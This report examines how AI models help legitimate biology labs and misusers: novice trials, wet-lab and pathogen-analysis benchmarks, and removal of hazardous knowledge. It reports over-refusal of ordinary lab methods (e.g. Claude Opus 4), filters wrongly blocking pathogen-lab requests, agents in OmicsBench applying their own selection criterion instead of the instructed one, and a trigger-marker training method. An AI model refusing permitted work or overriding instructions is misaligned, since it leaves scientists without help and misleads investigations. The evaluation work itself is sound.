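People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded a picture to the model, so they never used the skill that the photograph tests measure.

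Hong and colleagues found that heavier users of the models weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit. UK AISI reports that novices in its internal studies who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Persistence may explain both their heavier use and their success.

### Scientists and machines that run the experiments

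The third kind of study is closest to legitimate research but has the weakest comparisons. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. Molecular cloning, which means copying pieces of DNA, is routine in molecular biology.

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes a collaboration between OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 proposed changes to a protocol, human scientists carried them out and gave it the results, and it used those results to propose new changes. This is much more like the plant biologist's situation than a set of exam questions is, because the model had to respond to what happened in the lab and the measured results came from real experiments.

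However, a 79-fold gain in efficiency does not make research 79 times faster. If a laboratory already gets enough copies of its DNA from the old protocol, a better yield won't speed up its work. The study also started with a standard protocol that worked, so it measured optimization more than the diagnosis of a failure. The factor of 79 compares the new protocol with the old one. To estimate uplift, researchers would also have to know how much the same scientists would have improved the protocol in the same time without GPT-5, since they might well have found some improvement themselves.

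#### What models can't answer from the page

*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents in simulated laboratories, where they can request experiments up to a budget. Its researchers chose 33 tasks whose starting materials lacked the decisive data and refused every request for an experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 and a DeepSeek model both failed all 33. With the normal budget, the DeepSeek model passed 6, and at least one of the agents in the full test passed 28.

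So even a strong model can't work out why an experiment failed when a necessary measurement is missing. The researchers chose these tasks for that reason, so we can't infer from the zero how often real failures are like this. But it does explain how a model could score well on the VCT and still be unable to say why the plant biologist's picture is blank, since she may have to run two more controls before anyone can.

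Automated laboratories let a machine run those experiments itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 review, concludes that these laboratories have closed parts of the loop from design to analysis under limited conditions, but don't amount to a general scientist working unattended. ChemCrow, for instance, combines a language model with 18 chemistry tools and has carried out selected syntheses within an expert-designed workflow.

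As a warning, the review also notes that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making new materials, published a correction in January 2026 to its claims about how new the materials were and how the syntheses had turned out. The review still accepts A-Lab as evidence that the parts of such a system can work together. A laboratory can run its instruments successfully and still be wrong about what it made, so the operation of the instruments and the claims about the product need separate checks.

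### Why a novice trial says little about a trained laboratory

Hong and colleagues designed their trial to test whether a novice without help could learn skills that someone might misuse. Nearly every design choice that suited this question makes the trial a poor guide to the plant biologist's laboratory.

| | Participants in the trial | A trained laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An objective and no protocol | A protocol that has worked before, there or elsewhere |
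| Equipment | Available, but unfamiliar | In regular use |
| Other people | No outside help, with email and chat blocked | Colleagues and suppliers |
| Checking advice | Little basis for spotting a mistake | Controls, records of past runs, specialist software |
| Models | From mid-2025, without safety classifiers | Newer, usually with safeguards on |
| Result that counts | The task completed within eight weeks | A sound result, sooner or at lower cost |

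The last row also poses a problem because very few novices finished the core sequence, which left the trial little room to show a benefit. A trial of trained scientists on a routine method could have the reverse problem. If 95% of them would succeed without the model, completion rates could barely rise, even if the model halved the time they needed.

Some legitimate researchers resemble the participants. A new student who has never grown cells may well get started faster with a model, and the trial is reasonable evidence for that. But students normally have a supervisor to ask, and the participants did not, so the benefit could be smaller for students.

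The trial is also weak evidence for the most worrying offensive reading. A microbiologist with bad intentions also has training and equipment, so a result from novices may be as poor a guide to his case as it is to the plant biologist's.

### Whether experts gain more or less than novices

Experts may gain more because they can act on good advice. Hong and colleagues take this view, suggesting that experts ask more precise questions, recognize wrong answers and fit suggestions into work they already understand. But experts may gain less because they often know the answer already.

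An experiment recovers if somebody identifies the right cause and then carries out the fix correctly, so the share of experiments that recover is the product of those two probabilities. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Person | Finds the cause alone | Finds it with a model | Carries out the fix | Recovered per 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1 → 5 |
| Expert, familiar method | 80% | 85% | 95% | 76 → 81 |
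| Expert, unfamiliar method | 30% | 65% | 80% | 24 → 52 |

The novice has the largest relative gain, recovering five times as many experiments. The expert using an unfamiliar method has by far the largest absolute gain, 28 more recovered experiments per 100, compared with five per 100 for the same expert using a familiar method. A misuse assessor may care about the novice's relative gain and a laboratory manager about the expert's absolute gain, so they could disagree about who gains more while looking at the same data.

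The model can also make the expert's results worse, and she gains from it only if she knows when to ignore its advice. If it finds the right cause 60% of the time and she always follows it, she recovers 57 of her 100 experiments on the familiar method, compared with 76 without the model.

The evidence is thin but weakly suggests that experts gain more. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for experts and 0.25 for students. However, the differences weren't statistically significant, the trial scored written answers for a misuse assessment, and GPT-4 is long out of date. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much a model helped people grow cells, but all their participants were close to being novices.

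The VCT results suggest that experts have something to learn, since virologists scored 22.1% on hard questions in their own field. The test doesn't measure how often such questions come up, and an expert who meets one a year gains little from a model that answers half of them. Scientists moving into a neighboring field, the group in the last row of the table, probably meet them more often.

### Measuring uplift for legitimate research

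No one seems to have run a laboratory trial with trained scientists comparable to the one with novices yet. UK AISI says it plans to measure how AI affects the pace of research and how much it helps a range of users, which would be a start.

One practical design is to randomize access to a model each time a scientist in a participating laboratory reports a failed experiment. With or without the model, she can still consult colleagues, use a search engine and get advice from suppliers. Before she sees any of the model's output, she writes down how often she has used the method and what she thinks went wrong. If her own diagnosis was already right, it is not counted as uplift from the model.

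The trial would then record three results:

- **Time to a working experiment.** The clock runs from the reported failure to the first run in which all the controls behave as they should. Experiments that never recover have to count for the full length of the follow-up. Otherwise a model that persuades people to abandon difficult work would look fast.
- **Failed runs avoided.** Each further failure costs materials, hours and sometimes samples that nobody can replace. This is also where bad advice shows up, because a confident wrong answer sends the scientist off to do another useless run.
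- **Reproducibility.** Somebody else, ideally in another laboratory, follows the repaired protocol and checks whether it gives the same result.

Leaving out reproducibility could change the conclusion considerably. In a hypothetical case, a model cuts the average time to a working experiment from 15 working days to 10, a saving of a third. But a second laboratory can reproduce only 60% of those experiments, compared with 80% of the ones repaired without a model. Dividing the time by the share reproduced gives 16.7 days per reproducible result with the model and 18.8 without it, a saving of about a ninth.

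If a trial randomizes by experiment, scientists can carry what they learn from the model into later experiments assigned to be done without it, which would make the model look less useful than it is. Randomizing whole laboratories avoids this problem but requires many more laboratories. They differ so much that, in a small trial, researchers could easily mistake differences between laboratories for an effect of the model.

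## Reading pathogen characterization scores for both sides

Suppose a dozen people fall ill after eating in the same canteen. A microbiologist at a regional public health laboratory grows bacteria from their samples, sequences the DNA and compares it with a database. The bacteria are *Salmonella*, nearly identical in all twelve patients, and they carry a gene that usually makes one antibiotic ineffective. The patients were therefore probably infected from the same source, and their doctors know which drug to avoid.

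Pathogen characterization means identifying a disease-causing organism and inferring its properties from sequence, laboratory and clinical data. Clinical laboratories need it to guide treatment, and surveillance programs need it to detect when cases in different towns belong to one outbreak. Basic researchers use it to study how microbes evolve and cause disease. Companies that make DNA to order need a version of it to recognize sequences from dangerous organisms.

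Misuse assessors test pathogen characterization skills because someone planning harm might otherwise need an expert to explain what an organism's data mean. On the offensive reading, a high score means the model replaces part of that expertise, while on the defensive reading it means the model helps laboratories recognize an outbreak sooner.

### Sequence and database questions

LAB-Bench, the 2024 test set that includes ProtocolQA, has two relevant parts. SeqQA has 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences, and DbQA has 520 that require looking something up in a biological database. Both test general molecular biology, not pathogens in particular. Each question is multiple-choice, and one option is "Insufficient information" (*EMBL AI Librarian*, 2026).

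That option makes it possible to report three numbers. Coverage is the share of questions the model tries to answer, precision is the share of those answers that are right, and accuracy is the share of all questions it gets right, so accuracy = coverage × precision. Here are two invented models with the same accuracy:

| | Right | Wrong | "Insufficient information" | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
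|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 80 | 4 | 16 | 84% | 95% | 80% |

The microbiologist would much rather have model B, because she can look up 16 open questions herself but can't easily spot 20 wrong answers among 100.

In LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with open ones. SeqQA2 has 20 types of task with 20 versions of each. The model gets the sequence in the prompt or in a file, or has to retrieve it. Some tasks have many correct answers, so a program checks whether the model's answer would work. DbQA2 has only 86 questions. They cover more obscure database entries, which a model is less likely to remember from training.

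The models did reasonably well when they were given a sequence, especially if they could run code, but very poorly when they had to retrieve it. DbQA2 remained one of the hardest parts of the test even with web search. The microbiologist already has her patients' sequences, but she has to compare them with database records to interpret them, so an average over both kinds of task would overstate how much the models could help her.

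Scores also varied a lot within SeqQA2. Models were better at judging a sequence as a whole than at finding or changing an exact stretch of it, where one wrong letter can make the answer wrong. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) found that an agent harness, software that breaks questions into explicit steps and runs them as code, improved the results of all four models tested, though some multi-step sequence tasks stayed difficult.

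### Agents that analyze raw data

Newer tests require an agent to produce a finished analysis from data files. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) includes metagenomics, in which researchers sequence all the genetic material in a sample and work out which organisms it came from. Surveillance laboratories do similar work. But the benchmark's tasks are chosen to resemble software engineering, so success mainly shows that an agent can run a standard series of programs. Some tasks are also marked as having no simple right or wrong result.

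*BixBench3* (Koch et al., 2026) tested agents on 20 tasks from published studies. The scientist chooses the question and the general method, and the agent does the rest. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.48. Average scores fell from 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data to 0.10 on larger ones. The data for one bacterial genome usually take up a few gigabytes at most, so this drop matters less for the canteen investigation than for a program that sequences everything in a city's sewage.

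A different weakness could affect even a small investigation. *OmicsBench* (2026), which has 97 tasks divided into 662 subtasks, found that agents often selected results using their own criterion instead of the one in their instructions. If the laboratory assigns two samples to the same outbreak only when their genomes differ in at most ten places, an agent that uses twenty instead could add unrelated patients to the outbreak and send inspectors to the wrong kitchen.

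Most of these scores depend on the final result. *BIABench* (2026), a test of 16 image-analysis tasks, adds a second score for the process. A model gives this score by judging the agent's choice of method and quality control against an expert's checklist. Public laboratories would benefit from the same approach in tests of sequence analysis, since a correct result reached without checks gives little reason to trust the next one.

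### What a public laboratory needs besides interpretation

A model that can identify an organism from its DNA can do so for both attackers and defenders, if it accepts their requests. A public laboratory needs more than this identification before a doctor or health authority can act on the result. The table lists the other requirements, with a way to test how much a model helps with each.

| Need | What goes wrong without it | A possible test |
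|---|---|---|
| A usable sample | A late or badly stored sample contains too little of the organism | Include poor samples and see whether the model asks for new ones |
| A validated assay, meaning a test whose error rates the laboratory has measured | Nobody knows how often a positive result is false | Check whether the model keeps to the laboratory's written procedure and limits |
| Calibrated uncertainty | A doctor treats a guess as a diagnosis | See whether answers the model calls 90% certain are right about 90% of the time |
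| Quality control | Contamination makes unrelated patients look like one outbreak | Include runs in which a control failed |
| Reporting | The right result arrives late or omits a limitation | Have doctors and health officials act on the model's reports |

A question-and-answer score measures none of these. LAB-Bench's "Insufficient information" option comes closest, but it shows only whether a model declines to answer, not its confidence in the answers it gives.

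The score also omits much of what a misuser would need, including materials, equipment and practical skill. A high score is therefore evidence, for both sides, only that the model can interpret data somebody has already collected and prepared.

### The bacteriophage experiment

Much laboratory work can remain after a model generates candidate genomes, as an experiment from August 2026 illustrates. According to CSIS, researchers used genomic language models, which learn patterns from DNA instead of text, to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. The researchers made and tested nearly 300 of the candidates and recovered 16 viable viruses.

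About 5% of the tested candidates worked, even though the researchers had already filtered them by computer. If the researchers could have reliably predicted viability from the sequences alone, they would not have needed to test so many in the laboratory.

The 5% isn't an error rate for characterization. New genomes are harder to judge than the canteen's *Salmonella*, which has thousands of well-studied relatives. The researchers may also have accepted a high failure rate to get more unusual designs. We also can't tell how much the filtering helped without knowing how many unfiltered candidates would have worked.

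Producing sixteen working genomes is still a notable result, and CSIS treats it as a new capability. But the work needed expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. CSIS therefore expects such tools to help well-resourced laboratories and trained insiders more than novices. In both offense and defense, the people who would benefit most are those who can already test what a model proposes.

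### Removing hazardous knowledge and measuring the loss

If hazardous and ordinary biology depend on the same knowledge, removing hazardous knowledge from a model should also make it worse at ordinary biology. Researchers have tried this with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark from 2024. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about facts that relate to biological risk but are not themselves dangerous.

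WMDP-Bio is no longer hard, as four open-weight models score 78% to 86% on it in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Its answers are also easy to guess. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models got at least half the questions right when shown only the answer choices. The researchers therefore made a harder version without the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly.

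#### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues then trained models from scratch, with and without documents related to this material. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the last phase a second program could restore documents flagged by mistake.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
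|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, harder version | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP-Bio, without seeing the answer choices together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

On the second test, filtering lowered the models' scores to roughly the level of random guessing, while their general knowledge scores fell by at most 1.7 points. This suggests that a model can lose most of the targeted facts and keep nearly all of its other knowledge.

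The separate measure of harmless biology covered only high-school and college questions. The researchers left out virology and medical genetics because these subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio, but they are also the subjects where a public laboratory would be most likely to notice a loss.

There is reason to expect one. A published sample of the filter's terms includes "virological surveillance", "inactivated vaccine" and "metagenomic next-generation sequencing". *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the filter caught 98% of the target documents, its precision was only 44%, so more than half of what it flagged in that evaluation was material it was not meant to remove.

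Filters do less damage to other knowledge when they remove smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical knowledge as a stand-in. The largest model scored near chance on medical exams, slightly worse than normal on biology, and no worse on other subjects. But they counted virology as part of the medicine to be removed, so their result can't show whether harmless virology would survive the filter.

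#### Measuring virology itself

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) applied several safeguards to existing models and compared the resulting drop in WMDP-Bio scores with the drop on MMLU's virology questions. Two of the methods in the table, RMU and NPO, are forms of unlearning, which changes a trained model to suppress what it knows. Refusal training teaches the model to decline hazardous questions.

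The researchers' own method, Token Inoculation, adds a special marker to hazardous text during training. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and refuse them otherwise. The company running the model never supplies the marker. The table shows results for a model with 14 billion parameters that had to write its own answers. Each loss is given as a share of the original model's correct answers.

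| Method | WMDP-Bio answers lost | Virology answers lost | Virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Inoculation | 88% | 14% | 30% |
| RMU | 80% | 28% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 95% | 37% | 48% |
| NPO | 94% | 84% | 0% |

Every method reduced both hazardous and virology answers but reduced hazardous answers more, so the two are at least partly separable. The size of the virology loss depended heavily on the method, which means that much of the loss comes from imprecise methods rather than unavoidable overlap. Refusal training and NPO removed almost the same share of hazardous answers, but NPO reduced virology answers by more than twice as much.

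Token Inoculation is weaker evidence about whether the knowledge is separable, because it leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model and only keeps it out of the answers. The exact losses are also uncertain, partly because each method had only one run in this format. The original model also answered only about 57 of the 166 virology questions correctly, so Token Inoculation's 14% loss is about eight questions.

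How the model fails also matters to the microbiologist. After refusal training, the model refuses to help, and she can look elsewhere. After RMU, the model answered every virology question but got about 75% wrong, up from 66% before RMU. She might not notice the drop in accuracy until she had acted on a wrong answer.

All these measures use written questions or text prediction. A model could lose facts about viruses and still compare two genomes well by running the right program, or it could keep the facts and fail at the comparison. Repeating SeqQA2 or a metagenomics task after each kind of removal would test characterization much more directly.

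### What safeguards leave for legitimate laboratories

Developers also screen biology requests and train models to refuse some of them. *BioTIER* (2026) describes many developers as choosing between refusing broad categories of biology and allowing wide access that may include dangerous details. Refusal rates vary widely. Claude Opus 4 declined more than half of SecureBio's questions about ordinary laboratory methods, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, declined 0.6% of the questions in WMDP-Bio.

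An average rate of wrongly blocked requests can hide a serious problem for one group of users. Suppose a service receives a million legitimate requests, of which 10,000 come from laboratories that study pathogens. Its filter wrongly blocks 40% of those and 0.1% of the rest. That makes 4,990 wrongly blocked requests, so the developer could truthfully report an overall rate of 0.5%. A useful report would give separate rates for clinical, surveillance and research requests.

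Trusted access, in which a developer relaxes safeguards for users it has checked, could restore some of what laboratories lose, as it does for some cyber defenders. Two of the removal methods suggest ways to do this in biology:

- O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dual-use information if it was in the prompt. They suggest that a company could connect its model to a database of such information only for trusted users.
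- Shilov and colleagues trained a small model to store biology in a separate set of parameters, which they could then delete. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that this approach can produce two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

The first finding also means that a laboratory could recover some of a filtered model's lost knowledge by giving it the laboratory's own reference texts, although a misuser with the right documents could do the same. Circuit breaking, another safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tested, disrupts how a model processes hazardous topics. It also made models worse at using such texts, which hinders both the laboratory and the misuser.

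A public laboratory can check the safeguards by resubmitting requests from past investigations and counting how many the model refuses. It should do this before an outbreak, because the developer may need time to approve an application for trusted access.
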